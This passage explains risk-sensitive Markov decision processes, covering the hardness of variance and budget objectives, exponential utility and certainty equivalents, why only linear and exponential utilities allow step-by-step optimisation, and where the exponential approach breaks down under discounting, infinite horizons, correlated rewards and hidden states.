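Variance is easier to evaluate. If the next reward is r and the total after it is W′, the square of their sum is r² + 2rW′ + W′². Under a Markov policy, the expectation of each term follows from the mean and mean square of W′ at the next state, so one backward pass is enough to compute the variance. The following table assumes that the process never returns to a state.

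| Objective | Evaluating a Markov policy | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | polynomial | polynomial |
| Mean with a limit on variance | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Chance of staying within a budget | PP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The proof of PSPACE-completeness starts from a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to take or skip the next number in a list. The first player wins if the numbers taken add up to a target. With the list 2, 3, 3 and a target of 5, the first player can win by taking the 2 and then taking the last 3 only if the opponent skipped the first 3. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete in general. Haase and Kiefer replace the opponent with coin tosses, so the agent hits the target with certainty only if its strategy would win against every sequence of moves an opponent could make.

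This proves that hitting an exact total is hard, but an agent that only has to stay within a budget could skip every number. Haase and Kiefer therefore give it a reason to incur costs. Whenever the agent incurs a cost k, the process stops immediately with probability k/M, where M is very large. Any run that doesn't stop early goes over budget. The chance of success is roughly the total cost divided by M, as long as that cost fits the budget, so the agent should incur as much cost as the budget allows.

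If the process can return to earlier states and the goal may combine several limits, such as a total between 10 and 20, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Haase and Kiefer left open whether a single budget is equally hard in such processes. Balaji and colleagues studied a closely related problem, reaching a goal within H steps, where each step uses one unit of the budget. They proved that deciding whether a given first action is best for this purpose is EXPTIME-complete.

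The budget problem becomes harder still if costs can be negative and the process has no last step. Suppose a gambler wins 2 or loses 1 on each toss of a fair coin, and let p be the chance of ever falling below the starting amount. The first toss loses with probability ½. After a win, the gambler has to fall by one unit three times, each with probability p, so p = ½ + ½p³. The probability is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which is irrational even though every number in the problem is rational.

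*Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) connects such problems to an open question about sequences in which each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. No known algorithm can always decide whether such a sequence ever becomes negative. An algorithm that could always decide whether the best chance of meeting a limit on the total exceeds a given number would also solve this sequence problem.

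### What the hardness results do not show

A hardness result concerns the worst case. It rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but the instances people want to solve may be much easier than those in the proof. Linear programming is a well-known example. Littman and colleagues reported in 1995 that the polynomial-time algorithms then available were extremely slow in practice, while the simplex method usually did well, even though it takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems.

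*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) presents an algorithm for maximizing the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In general, the algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve. In their numerical tests, it always found the best policy for choosing investments and for controlling a queue, but found only local optima for managing an inventory. They also prove that it finds the best policy in the investment problem, which has a special structure. Mannor and Tsitsiklis leave open whether other special structures make mean-variance problems easier.

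Some of the results also depend on numbers with many digits. If a traveller has a limit of 15 hours and counts in whole minutes, the time used so far can take only 901 values, from 0 to 900. Including it in the state multiplies the number of states by 901, which a computer can often handle. The 3SAT result doesn't depend on large numbers, so measuring rewards in coarser units would not remove that difficulty.

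Most of the proofs concern exact answers, and an approximate answer may be much easier to find. If all the rewards in the {3, 1, 1} example were a thousand times smaller, the lowest possible variance would be 0.00000025. The answer to the zero-variance question would still be no, but a variance that small would rarely matter in practice. The exact chance of staying within a budget under a fixed policy is PP-hard to compute, but 10,000 simulated runs estimate it to within one percentage point about 95 per cent of the time. Simulating a fixed policy doesn't solve the separate problem of finding a good one.

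The difficulty also depends on the question being asked. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) reports that, when no cost is negative, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some policy is certain to stay within a budget, or has any chance of doing so. The problem is PSPACE-hard only for probability thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. When costs can be positive or negative, *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the expected total cost of reaching a goal. The paper also studies whether some policy is certain to meet at least one of several limits on the total. This problem has a pseudopolynomial algorithm, and both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs, so it is unlikely to be NP-hard.

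Not every curved utility makes the problem harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that with exponential utility, solving a modified Bellman equation gives the best policy without adding the accumulated reward to the state.

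## Why does exponential utility still allow step-by-step optimisation?

An agent with exponential utility maximises E[−exp(−aW)], where the risk coefficient a is positive if the agent dislikes risk. Like the square root, this function is curved, so the agent cares about more than the average total. Unlike the square root, it lets the agent forget what it has already received. If the agent has collected c so far and will collect W′ from now on, then

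exp(−a(c + W′)) = exp(−ac) × exp(−aW′)

The first factor is positive, and no later action can change it. It multiplies every continuation's score by the same amount, so the best continuation is the same for every c. This is also true under a plain sum, where past rewards add the same amount to every score.

### Two forms of the recursion

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, built an algorithm on this property. Let D_t(s) be the lowest value of E[exp(−a(r_t + … + r_T))] that the agent can reach from state s at step t. The agent wants this number to be low, because its utility carries a minus sign. Since a now stands for the risk coefficient, let b stand for an action and r(s, b, s′) for the reward when b leads from s to s′. Then

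D_t(s) = min over b of Σ p(s′ | s, b) exp(−a r(s, b, s′)) D_{t+1}(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and D_{T+1} is 1 in every state because exp(0) = 1. The earlier proof of the Bellman equation needs only one change, which is that the reward multiplies the future instead of adding to it. The exponential factors are positive, so a better continuation in one state still never makes the whole worse. (If a is negative, the agent seeks risk. Its utility is then exp(−ax) without the minus sign, and it takes the maximum.)

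The numbers D are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them into certainty equivalents, C_t(s) = −(1/a) log D_t(s), where log is the natural logarithm. For a positive a, the recursion becomes

C_t(s) = max over b of −(1/a) log Σ p(s′ | s, b) exp(−a[r(s, b, s′) + C_{t+1}(s′)])

The square bracket contains the reward plus the value of the next state, as in the additive case. Only the averaging over next states is different. *Risk Sensitive MDPs*, a set of lecture notes, gives both forms for an agent that minimises costs.

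Suppose the can-collecting robot has a = 1, always finds 2 cans when it searches with a high battery, and always earns 0.8 by waiting. With one step left, a high battery is worth 2 and a low one 0.8, as before. With two steps left, searching with a high battery earns 2 and leaves an even chance of a next state worth 2 or 0.8. That gamble averages 1.4, but its certainty equivalent is 1.23, so searching is worth 3.23 instead of 3.4. The value of searching with a low battery drops from 0.9 to −0.33, because the robot gives more weight to running flat. A risk-seeking robot with a = −1 would search with a low battery on the last step, because it values the even chance of 2 or −3 at 1.31, compared with 0.8 for waiting.

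### The 0-or-96 example again

With a = 0.1, the sure 4 in the second stage gives exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.670, and the gamble between 10 and 0 gives ½(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.684. Lower is better, so the agent takes the sure 4. The gamble's certainty equivalent is −10 × log 0.684 ≈ 3.80.

A first payment of 96 multiplies both numbers by exp(−9.6), or about 0.000068, so the agent still prefers the sure 4. It values the gamble at 3.80 whatever it received before. The agent with square-root utility had to remember the first payment because it valued the same gamble at 2.50 after receiving 0 and at 4.94 after receiving 96.

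The certainty equivalents of the two stages also add up. The first payment alone has a certainty equivalent of −10 × log ½(1 + exp(−9.6)) ≈ 6.93, and the whole problem is worth 6.93 + 4 = 10.93. With square-root utility, the first payment alone is worth 24, but following it with the sure 4 gives 36, not 24 + 4 = 28. The certainty equivalents add under exponential utility here because the second stage is the same after 0 and after 96, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations. When the first outcome affects what comes next, as with the robot's battery, the value of the next state must stay inside the logarithm.

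At a = 0.05 the agent is less cautious. It values the gamble at 4.38 and takes it. As before, its choice is the same after either payment. The first stage is worth 13.70 and the whole problem 18.08. The agent switches from the sure payment to the gamble when a falls below about 0.082.

This independence from the past has drawbacks. The first payment averages 48, yet the agent with a = 0.1 values it at 6.93, and replacing the 96 with a million would not noticeably raise that value. Half the runs would still begin with 0, which is enough to keep the certainty equivalent below (log 2)/a ≈ 6.93. The agent would therefore pay up to 3.80 for an even chance of 10, but less than 7 for an even chance of a million. It also can't take more risks as it gets richer, as many people do, because its choices would then have to depend on what it already has.

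Rescaling the utility to u = (1 − exp(−aW))/a, so that a total of 0 has utility 0, puts it in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's form for memoryless preferences, r(t) + m(t)u(τ). If transition t pays r and the rest of the trajectory pays W′, then

(1 − exp(−a(r + W′)))/a = (1 − exp(−ar))/a + exp(−ar) × (1 − exp(−aW′))/a

The first term on the right is r(t), and the multiplier m(t) is exp(−ar). At a = 0.1, a payment of 4 contributes 3.30 and multiplies future utility by 0.67. A payment of 96 contributes almost exactly 10 and multiplies future utility by 0.000068. Later payments then matter very little to the agent, but it still ranks its options in the same order. As a approaches 0, r(t) approaches r and m(t) approaches 1, which gives the plain sum.

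If the total has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its certainty equivalent is exactly μ − aσ²/2. (Marthe and colleagues write λ for −a and print μ + λσ², which omits the factor of 1/2.) For other distributions the formula is an approximation that is accurate only when the risks are small relative to 1/a. For the gamble between 10 and 0, it gives 3.75, close to the true 3.80. For the first payment, it gives 48 − 0.05 × 2,304 = −67.2, which can't be right because the payment can't be negative.

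Exponential utility is therefore a computable substitute for the mean minus a multiple of the variance when the risks are small. With larger risks the two differ, and exponential utility has the advantage that it always rises with the total, so the agent never throws away winnings to make outcomes more alike.

### What carries over from the additive case

Zhang (2016), in *Continuous-time Markov decision processes with exponential utility*, proves that memory is still unnecessary in undiscounted processes without a last step, provided that no cost is negative. The lowest value of E[exp(total cost)] satisfies the multiplicative equation, and deterministic Markov policies can get as close to it as policies with memory.

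*Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) uses such a recursion for a trader who buys and sells an asset to offset the risk of another position. The state contains the market's condition and the trader's current holding, but not the profit or loss so far, so an early loss doesn't change the later trades. If there is one asset and trading it costs a fixed percentage of the trade's value, the best rule is to do nothing while the holding is within a certain band and otherwise to trade to the nearer edge.

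An agent can also learn from samples, as long as it averages exponentials of the values rather than the values themselves. Marthe and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning for exponential utility, due to Vivek Borkar. In the notation used here, each update moves exp(−aQ(s, b)) a small distance towards exp(−a[r + max Q(s′, b′)]), where the maximum is over the next actions b′. If an agent with a = 0.1 averaged the gamble's payments of 10 and 0 directly, it would learn the mean, 5. Averaging exp(−1) and 1 instead gives 0.684, which converts to the correct value, 3.80.

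For processes that never end, Howard and Matheson look for the stationary policy with the highest certain-equivalent gain, the long-run certainty equivalent per step. *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), a summary of their article, explains how to compute it. Under a fixed policy, each backward step multiplies the list of D values by the same matrix, with entries p(s′ | s) exp(−ar). After many steps, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, κ, determines how fast the values shrink or grow, and the gain is −(1/a) log κ. For the robot that searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, κ is 0.296 at a = 1, so the gain is 1.22 cans per step, compared with an average of 1.33. To find the best policy, Howard and Matheson alternate between evaluating a policy this way and improving its action in each state.

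The linear program does not carry over in its simple form. In the 0-or-96 example at a = 0.1, gambling only after 96 and gambling only after 0 have the same occupancy measure, but the first policy is worth 10.93 and the second 10.73. Zhang calls the methods based on such measures "more delicate and underdeveloped" for exponential utility.

### Why no other smooth utility works

According to *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes*, Howard and Matheson assumed that adding the same amount to every prize in a lottery raises the lottery's certainty equivalent by that amount. They called this the delta property and noted that only linear and exponential utilities satisfy it. This has a short proof if the utility function U is increasing and has two continuous derivatives.

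Suppose that adding a sure amount c to two gambles never changes which is better. Then E[U(X)] and E[U(c + X)] rank all gambles X in the same order. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two such scores can differ only in their zero and unit, so

U(c + x) = α(c) + β(c)U(x)

where α(c) and β(c) > 0 do not depend on x. Differentiating with respect to x removes α and gives U′(c + x) = β(c)U′(x). Setting x = 0 gives β(c) = U′(c)/U′(0). (U′(0) can't be zero, because then U′ would be zero everywhere and U would be constant.) We can choose the unit of utility so that U′(0) = 1, and then

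U′(c + x) = U′(c)U′(x)

The slope of U therefore turns sums into products, so U′(x + c) = U′(x)U′(c). Differentiating with respect to c and setting c = 0 gives U″(x) = −aU′(x), where a = −U″(0). The only solution with U′(0) = 1 is U′(x) = exp(−ax). Integrating gives U(x) = x if a = 0 and U(x) = (1 − exp(−ax))/a otherwise, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), working in mathematical finance, reached the same family without assuming an expected utility. In *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, they consider ways of reducing a random payment to one number. They prove that if this number depends only on the payment's distribution, rises whenever the payment improves, and stays consistent over time, then under some technical conditions it must be the certainty equivalent of some increasing utility.

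The square root qualifies for positive totals, which fits the earlier finding that an agent maximising E[√W] never abandons its plan. But in finance, adding c in cash must also raise a risk measure by c, which is the delta property. Kupper and Schachermayer show that only the entropic risk measure, the finance name for the exponential certainty equivalent, is dynamic, depends on the distribution alone, is time-consistent and is "relevant" (roughly, every possible loss affects it). Rosas and colleagues likewise report that this is the only family of certainty equivalents compatible with adding rewards.

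### Keeping track of the whole distribution

An algorithm might do better if it stored more than one number per state. Marthe and colleagues tested this idea with an algorithm that stores the complete distribution of total future reward for each state. Working backwards, it combines the distributions of the next states, adds the reward and picks the action whose distribution scores best under the objective. No computer could do this exactly in a large problem, since the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but the algorithm is useful in theory because it loses no information about the future.

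They call an objective Bellman optimisable if this algorithm finds the best policy in every undiscounted process with a finite horizon. They prove that the only continuous objectives with this property are the expected total, the exponential utilities, and objectives that rank distributions of the total in the same order as one of these. An objective is continuous if a small change in the distribution of the total causes only a small change in the score. The change in the distribution is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

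The first half of the proof shows that an optimisable objective must have the translation and independence properties introduced earlier. It uses one small decision process for each property. For translation, the agent receives a fixed reward c and then chooses between two gambles. The algorithm makes that choice before it takes c into account, so it chooses wrongly if adding c reverses the ranking. For independence, chance leads either to the choice between the two gambles or to a third gamble. The algorithm again chooses first, so it chooses wrongly if mixing in the third gamble reverses the ranking.

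In the second half, independence and continuity allow the use of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so the objective must be equivalent to an expected utility. Translation then forces the utility to be linear or exponential. Marthe and colleagues prove this last step by comparing an even gamble between 0 and h with its certainty equivalent φ(h). Adding x to both sides must preserve the indifference, so

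½U(x) + ½U(x + h) = U(x + φ(h))

Differentiating this twice with respect to h at h = 0 gives U″(x) = 4φ″(0)U′(x), which is the same differential equation as before with a = −4φ″(0).

The stored distributions don't help because they cover only what can happen from each state onwards. In the 0-or-96 example, they describe the second-stage gamble completely but leave out the first payment. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) agree that earlier methods of this kind could optimise only the expected utilities that ordinary dynamic programming already handles. To optimise other objectives, they add a summary of past rewards to the state.

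### Values that can be computed but not optimised

More objectives are computable if the policy is fixed. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) call a set of statistics Bellman closed if their values at one step can be computed from the reward and their values at the next step, using the same formula for every process. The mean is closed by itself. The variance isn't, but the mean and variance together are, and so are the first K moments E[W], E[W²], …, E[W^K] for any K.

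The median is not closed, because the medians of the branches are not enough to calculate the overall median. A sure 0 has a median of 0, and so does a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a larger gamble leads to one of these with probability 0.55 and to a sure 3 with probability 0.45. Its median is 0 if the first branch is the sure 0, but 2 if that branch is the smaller gamble.

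For statistics that are expectations of some function of the total, Rowland and colleagues found how far closedness extends. If a finite list of functions is closed, shifting any of them by a reward r must give a combination of the functions on the list and a constant. A theorem from 1970 says that every such list consists of combinations of functions of the form x^ℓ exp(λx), where ℓ is a whole number. If x^ℓ exp(λx) is needed, so are the same expressions with lower powers. For instance,

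(r + x) exp(λ(r + x)) = exp(λr)[r exp(λx) + x exp(λx)]

so the agent can compute the expectation of W exp(λW) if it also keeps track of the expectation of exp(λW). Marthe and colleagues state the undiscounted class with a single λ, but the theorem allows several on the same list.

An agent can therefore evaluate the utility U(x) = −exp(−0.1x) − exp(−0.01x) exactly for any fixed policy, using two numbers per state. But it still can't find the best policy by comparing actions state by state. In the 0-or-96 example, the first term is higher for the sure 4 by 0.0136, and the second is higher for the gamble by 0.0084. The sure 4 is therefore better after a first payment of 0. A first payment of 96 multiplies the first difference by 0.000068 and the second by 0.38, which makes the gamble better. Each term on its own would lead to the same choice after either payment, but the relative size of the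 two differences depends on the first payment.

For statistics outside the closed class, such as conditional value at risk, an algorithm can approximate the distribution in each state with N equally weighted points. Marthe and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and an N fixed in advance, the error grows at most with the square of the horizon and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They tested this with N = 1,000 on a chain of 70 steps, where each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The error grew roughly with the square of the number of steps but stayed well below the bound.

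An agent that maximises the median at each step can choose wrongly even when its estimates are exact. Between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, it takes the sure 1, which has the higher median. But if the agent reaches this choice with probability 0.55 and receives a sure 3 otherwise, taking the sure 1 gives an overall median of 1, while taking the gamble gives 2.

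### The worst-case total

Continuity looks like a technical condition, but the theorem would be false without it. Consider an agent that ranks policies only by the lowest total that can occur. It can use the recursion

V_t(s) = max over b of min over s′ of [ r(s, b, s′) + V_{t+1}(s′) ]

where the minimum covers every next state that has a positive probability. Adding a sure amount raises the worst case by that amount, and a better worst case in one branch never lowers the worst case overall. Backward recursion therefore finds an optimal policy, although the objective is neither an expected total nor an exponential utility.

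The worst case is the limit of the exponential family as a grows. This follows from writing the exponential certainty equivalent as the lowest value an adversary can achieve by replacing the true probabilities p with others, q. That value is the average total under q plus a penalty of 1/a for each unit of relative entropy, a measure of how far q departs from p. For the gamble between 10 and 0 at a = 0.1, the adversary lowers the probability of the 10 from 0.5 to 0.27. The average falls to 2.69, the penalty is 1.11, and the sum is 3.80, as before. As a grows, the penalty for each unit shrinks, and the adversary concentrates the probabilities on the worst outcome. *Risk Sensitive MDPs* connects the long-run version of the recursion to a game of this kind, and Rosas and colleagues obtain the Bellman equation for an agent facing an adversarial environment at the extreme end of the same family.

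The limit, the worst case, is not continuous in the distribution of payments. If a sure payment of 10 gains a one-in-a-million chance of being 0 instead, the distribution barely changes, but the worst case falls from 10 to 0. The exponential certainty equivalent falls less, to 9.98 at a = 1 and 1.38 at a = 10.

The worst-case total also reveals a slip in the independence property as Marthe and colleagues print it. They state that if one gamble is strictly better than another, it remains strictly better when both are mixed with the same third gamble. In the 0-or-96 example, after a first payment of 96, the sure 4 is strictly better because it guarantees a total of 100, while the gamble guarantees only 96. Seen from the start, the two options tie, because the worst case is 4 either way as long as the agent takes the sure payment after a 0.

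No objective can satisfy the strict version, because it includes mixtures in which the third gamble has probability 1 and the other two never occur. The proof in the paper's appendix establishes a weaker property, that mixing never reverses a strict preference, which the worst-case total satisfies. The theorem still holds, because for continuous objectives the weaker property rules out everything except the expected total and the exponential utilities.

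## Under what conditions does the exponential result fail?

So far, exponential utility has been almost as convenient as a plain sum, because the agent needs no record of past rewards and finds an optimal policy in one backward pass. But the theorem of Marthe and colleagues covers only undiscounted totals over a fixed number of steps, and the recursion also assumes that the agent sees the state and knows the probabilities. Without these assumptions, exponential utility has difficulties that additive value does not.

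### Discounting

An agent with a = 0.1 prefers a sure 4 to an even gamble between 10 and 0, which it values at 3.80. Suppose it discounts with γ = 0.5 and will face the same choice one step from now. In present terms, the sure payment is worth 2 and the gamble pays 5 or 0. This smaller gamble has a certainty equivalent of 2.19, so the agent plans to gamble.

The plan changes because a discounted payment of γ^t x enters the utility as exp(−aγ^t x). For a choice t steps ahead, the agent therefore behaves as if its risk coefficient were aγ^t. One step ahead, that coefficient is 0.05, below the value of about 0.082 at which the agent switches to the gamble.

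Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, give the general rule that multiplying a payment by c has the same effect on its certainty equivalent as changing the coefficient from a to ac and then multiplying the result by c. They point out that an agent could therefore prefer one option when it counts profit in dollars and another when it counts in cents. Converting the coefficient together with the money avoids this, since 0.1 for each dollar is 0.001 for each cent. Discounting shrinks the payments at every step but leaves a unchanged.

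Past rewards still drop out, so the agent only needs to know the date, or equivalently its current coefficient. Let C(s; a) be the best certainty equivalent of the discounted total from state s onwards, for an agent whose coefficient is a when it gets there. Then

C(s; a) = max over b of −(1/a) log Σ p(s′ | s, b) exp(−a[r(s, b, s′) + γC(s′; aγ)])

With a finite horizon, this takes no more work than before, since each step uses only one coefficient. Chung and Sobel considered this objective with discounting in 1987, though Hau and colleagues later believed they were the first to study it. Avila-Godoy, Brau and Fernandez-Gaucherand (1997) credit Chung and Sobel, among others, with dynamic programming results for finitely many states.

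The plan is time-consistent only if the agent shrinks its coefficient a over time. If it resets a to 0.1 at every step, it plans to gamble tomorrow but takes the sure 4 when tomorrow comes. This problem does not arise without discounting, and *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that a single policy is then optimal for every subproblem.

In an endless process, there may be no optimal stationary policy. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) illustrates this with a 1976 example by Stratton Jaquette. At every other step, the agent chooses between two gambles. One is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the other, which is safer, is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.5, each choice counts a quarter as much as the one before. The table gives the certainty equivalents for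 a = 1.

| Policy | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| Safer gamble once, then always the risky one | 1.64 |
| Always the safer gamble | 1.53 |
| Always the risky gamble | 1.21 |

The risky gamble has the higher mean, 2 against 1.4, and after the first choice the agent's coefficient is low enough that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher mean.

In endless processes, the coefficient approaches zero, so the agent eventually becomes almost risk-neutral. Hau and colleagues use this in an algorithm that solves the ordinary additive problem, follows the resulting stationary policy from step T′ onwards, and works backwards from T′ with the correct coefficients. The loss is at most aγ^(2T′)Δ²/8, where Δ is the width of the range of possible discounted totals.

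The exponent is 2T′ because the factor γ^T′ enters the bound twice. The certainty equivalent is below the mean by roughly half the risk-aversion coefficient times the variance. By step T′ the coefficient has shrunk by a factor of γ^T′, and discounting multiplies the shortfall by γ^T′ again. With a = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 10, the bound is 125 if the agent is risk-neutral from the start (T′ = 0), 1.8 if T′ is 20, and 0.003 if T′ is 50.

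Hau and colleagues also tested keeping the coefficient constant. They scored policies by the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which is the highest value, over all positive a, of the exponential certainty equivalent minus log(1/(1 − α))/a. A higher α means more caution, and they used 0.9. In a river-swimming problem, the correct method scored 303, a policy that ignored risk scored 300, and the constant coefficient scored 217. The constant coefficient also did worse than ignoring risk in a machine-replacement problem. In the other three problems, it did better than ignoring risk but worse than the correct method.

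### The search for the best stationary policy

A designer might accept some loss in exchange for a policy that does not depend on the date. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, claim to find the best stationary policy for the exponential utility of the discounted total. They solve

x(s, b) = exp(−a r(s, b)) Σ p(s′ | s, b) [min over b′ of x(s′, b′)]^γ

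and choose the action with the lowest x in each state. The equation has exactly one positive solution, because the update is a contraction on the logarithm of x. But the resulting policy is not always the best stationary one.

The reason is the exponent γ. If W′ is the total from the next state, the agent needs the expectation of exp(−aγW′). The equation instead raises the expectation of exp(−aW′) to the power γ, which amounts to using the coefficient a instead of aγ. The two expressions are equal only if W′ is certain.

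The choice between the sure 4 and the gamble becomes a counterexample if the process starts one step earlier. Lower values are better, and at the moment of choice the sure 4 gives 0.670 and the gamble 0.684, so the equation selects the sure 4. Measured from the start, however, the gamble is better, with ½(1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.803 against exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.819 for the sure 4. Both policies are stationary. In their proof, Thoppe and colleagues claim that the solution for a fixed policy is both at least and at most the true expectation, but only "at least" is correct in general.

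The equation does solve a different problem, in which the agent reapplies the exponential certainty equivalent at every step with the same coefficient. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that a stationary policy is optimal for an objective of this kind. Several papers on learning explicitly use such an objective, including *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

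### Endless processes without discounting

Without discounting, the coefficient stays constant, but the expected utility can be infinite. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, describe an agent that pays 1 at every step and reaches its goal with probability ½ each time. It pays a total of t with probability 1/2^t, so the expected cost is 2. The expected exponential disutility is

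Σ exp(at)/2^t = Σ (exp(a)/2)^t

where the sum runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each further step is half as likely but multiplies the disutility by exp(a). The sum is finite only if exp(a) is less than 2, or a < log 2 ≈ 0.693. The certainty equivalent of the cost is 3.9 at a = 0.6 and 8.3 at a = 0.69, and from log 2 onwards it is infinite.

Policies cannot be compared when their values are infinite. Another action that costs 2 per step and reaches the goal with the same probability is clearly worse. At a = log 2, however, both actions have an expected utility of minus infinity, so both are optimal by the formal definition.

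A program that solves the recursion as an ordinary equation may not detect the problem. In the example, the expected disutility D should satisfy D = exp(a)(½ + ½D). At a = 1 the only finite solution is −3.8, but D is an average of exponentials, so it can't be negative.

If all rewards have the same sign, the conditions that Liu and Koenig collect from earlier work guarantee a finite optimal value:

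| Rewards | Risk-averse agent | Risk-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | always finite | finite if every policy has a finite value |
| Never positive | finite if at least one policy has a finite value in every state | always finite |

A risk-averse agent whose rewards are never negative has a utility between −1 and 0, so its value cannot be infinite. If its rewards are never positive, the optimal value is finite as long as at least one policy has a finite value, because the agent can choose that policy. For a risk-seeking agent with positive rewards, every policy must have a finite value, since a single policy with an infinite value would make the optimum infinite. In all these cases, some stationary policy is optimal.

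When rewards can be both positive and negative, the value may not exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever, the running total alternates between 1 and 0, so its utility never converges. Liu and Koenig give conditions that exclude such processes, but with mixed rewards they prove most of their results only for stationary policies.

Discounting would keep bounded rewards from adding up to an infinite total. Liu and Koenig avoid it because it can make every optimal policy non-stationary, and because it represents interest, which often has no counterpart when human lives are at stake.

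### Long-run averages

When costs never stop, an agent can compare policies by the long-run certainty equivalent per step instead. For the best policy, Howard and Matheson's eigenvalue calculation leads to the equation

κh(s) = min over b of Σ p(s′ | s, b) exp(−a r(s, b, s′)) h(s′)

for a risk-averse agent. Here h(s) is positive and measures how bad it is to start in s, and the gain per step is −(1/a) log κ. With finitely many states and actions, a solution with a single κ exists if, under every stationary policy, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

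Without this connectedness, the gain can depend on the starting state even when the ordinary average does not. This happens to the earlier agent, which incurs a cost of 1 per step until it reaches its goal, if it then stays there at no cost. The agent is certain to reach the goal, so its ordinary long-run average cost is zero. But the chance that it has not arrived after n steps is 1/2^n, and the disutility in that case is exp(an). At a = 1, the product of the two grows by a factor of 1.36 per step. The long-run certainty equivalent is therefore a cost of 0.31 per step from the starting state and zero from the goal.

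The equation for κ then has no valid solution, because it requires κ = 1 at the goal, and κ = 1 makes h negative at the starting state. If a is below log 2, the product shrinks instead of growing, and the gain is zero from both states. So connectedness is sufficient but not always necessary, since the result can also hold without it when the risk coefficient is small enough.

### When the reward and the next state are linked

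With a plain sum of rewards, an agent can average the next reward and the value of the next state separately and add the results, even if the two are related. The recursion that Marthe and colleagues give for exponential utility also separates them, adding the certainty equivalent of the reward to that of the next state. This is correct in their model, where the two are independent once the agent has chosen its action, but it is wrong if they are correlated.

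Suppose an action gives either a reward of 10 and a next state worth 0, or no reward and a next state worth 10, with equal probability. The total is always 10. Evaluated separately at a = 0.1, the reward and the next state's value are each an even gamble between 10 and 0 with a certainty equivalent of 3.80, so their sum is 7.60. An agent that used this figure would choose a sure 9 over an action that always yields 10. If the reward of 10 instead came with the next state worth 10, the total would be 20 or 0, with a certainty equivalent of 5.66. The separate calculation would still give 7.60, and the agent would take too much risk.

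The can-collecting robot has this problem when it searches with a low battery, because running flat gives a reward of −3 but leaves the battery recharged. With two steps left and a = 1, the correct value of searching is −0.33, while the separate calculation gives −1.08.

The remedy is to keep the reward and the next state's value together inside the exponential. The recursion for C(s; a) above does this, and so does Zhang's equation, in which the cost may depend on the next state. Replacing a random reward with its mean, which is usual in additive problems, also doesn't work here because it removes part of the risk.

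### Hidden states

Sometimes the agent sees only clues about the state, as when a doctor treats an infection based on symptoms. If value is additive, the agent can replace the state with its belief, the probability of each possible state given everything observed. Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer explain in *Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2019) that the belief is no longer enough when risk matters.

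For example, a machine has a hidden fault with probability ½. If it is faulty, it has already caused undiscovered damage of 10. An agent with a = 0.1 must choose between a contract that pays 6 if the machine is faulty and one that pays 8 if it is sound. Including the damage, the first contract gives a total of −4 if the machine is faulty and 0 if it is sound, while the second gives −10 or 8. The certainty equivalents are −2.20 and −4.60, so the agent should take the first contract. If it considered only its belief and the payments, it would choose the second.

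The accumulated cost differs between the hidden states, so it no longer cancels out of the agent's decision. The agent must weight the probability of each state by the expected exponential of the past cost in that state. Here the weights are exp(1) for a faulty machine and 1 for a sound one, so the agent should act as if the probability of a fault were 73 per cent.

These weights form what the literature calls an information state. After action b and a new observation y, the agent can update them by

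w′(s′) = q(y | s′) Σ w(s) exp(−a r(s, b)) p(s′ | s, b)

where q(y | s′) is the probability of seeing y in state s′ and the sum runs over s. At a = 0 this is Bayes' rule, apart from a constant factor. If the agent can see every reward as it arrives, the accumulated total is the same for all hidden states and the ordinary belief is enough.

Exponential utility still has an advantage here because the agent has fewer numbers to track. For a general utility, the agent needs the joint probabilities of the hidden state and the accumulated cost. With 10 hidden states and 1,000 possible cost levels, that is 10,000 numbers. An exponential utility needs only 10 weights. Planning over these weights is still hard, just as planning over beliefs is hard for additive value.

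### Learning from samples

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities must estimate the expectation of exp(−aW) from experience, and rare bad outcomes can dominate that expectation. Suppose the total is −20 once in a million runs and 0 otherwise. At a = 1, the rare outcome contributes exp(20)/1,000,000 ≈ 485 to the expectation, and all the other runs together contribute about 1. The certainty equivalent is about −6.19, although the mean is only −0.00002.

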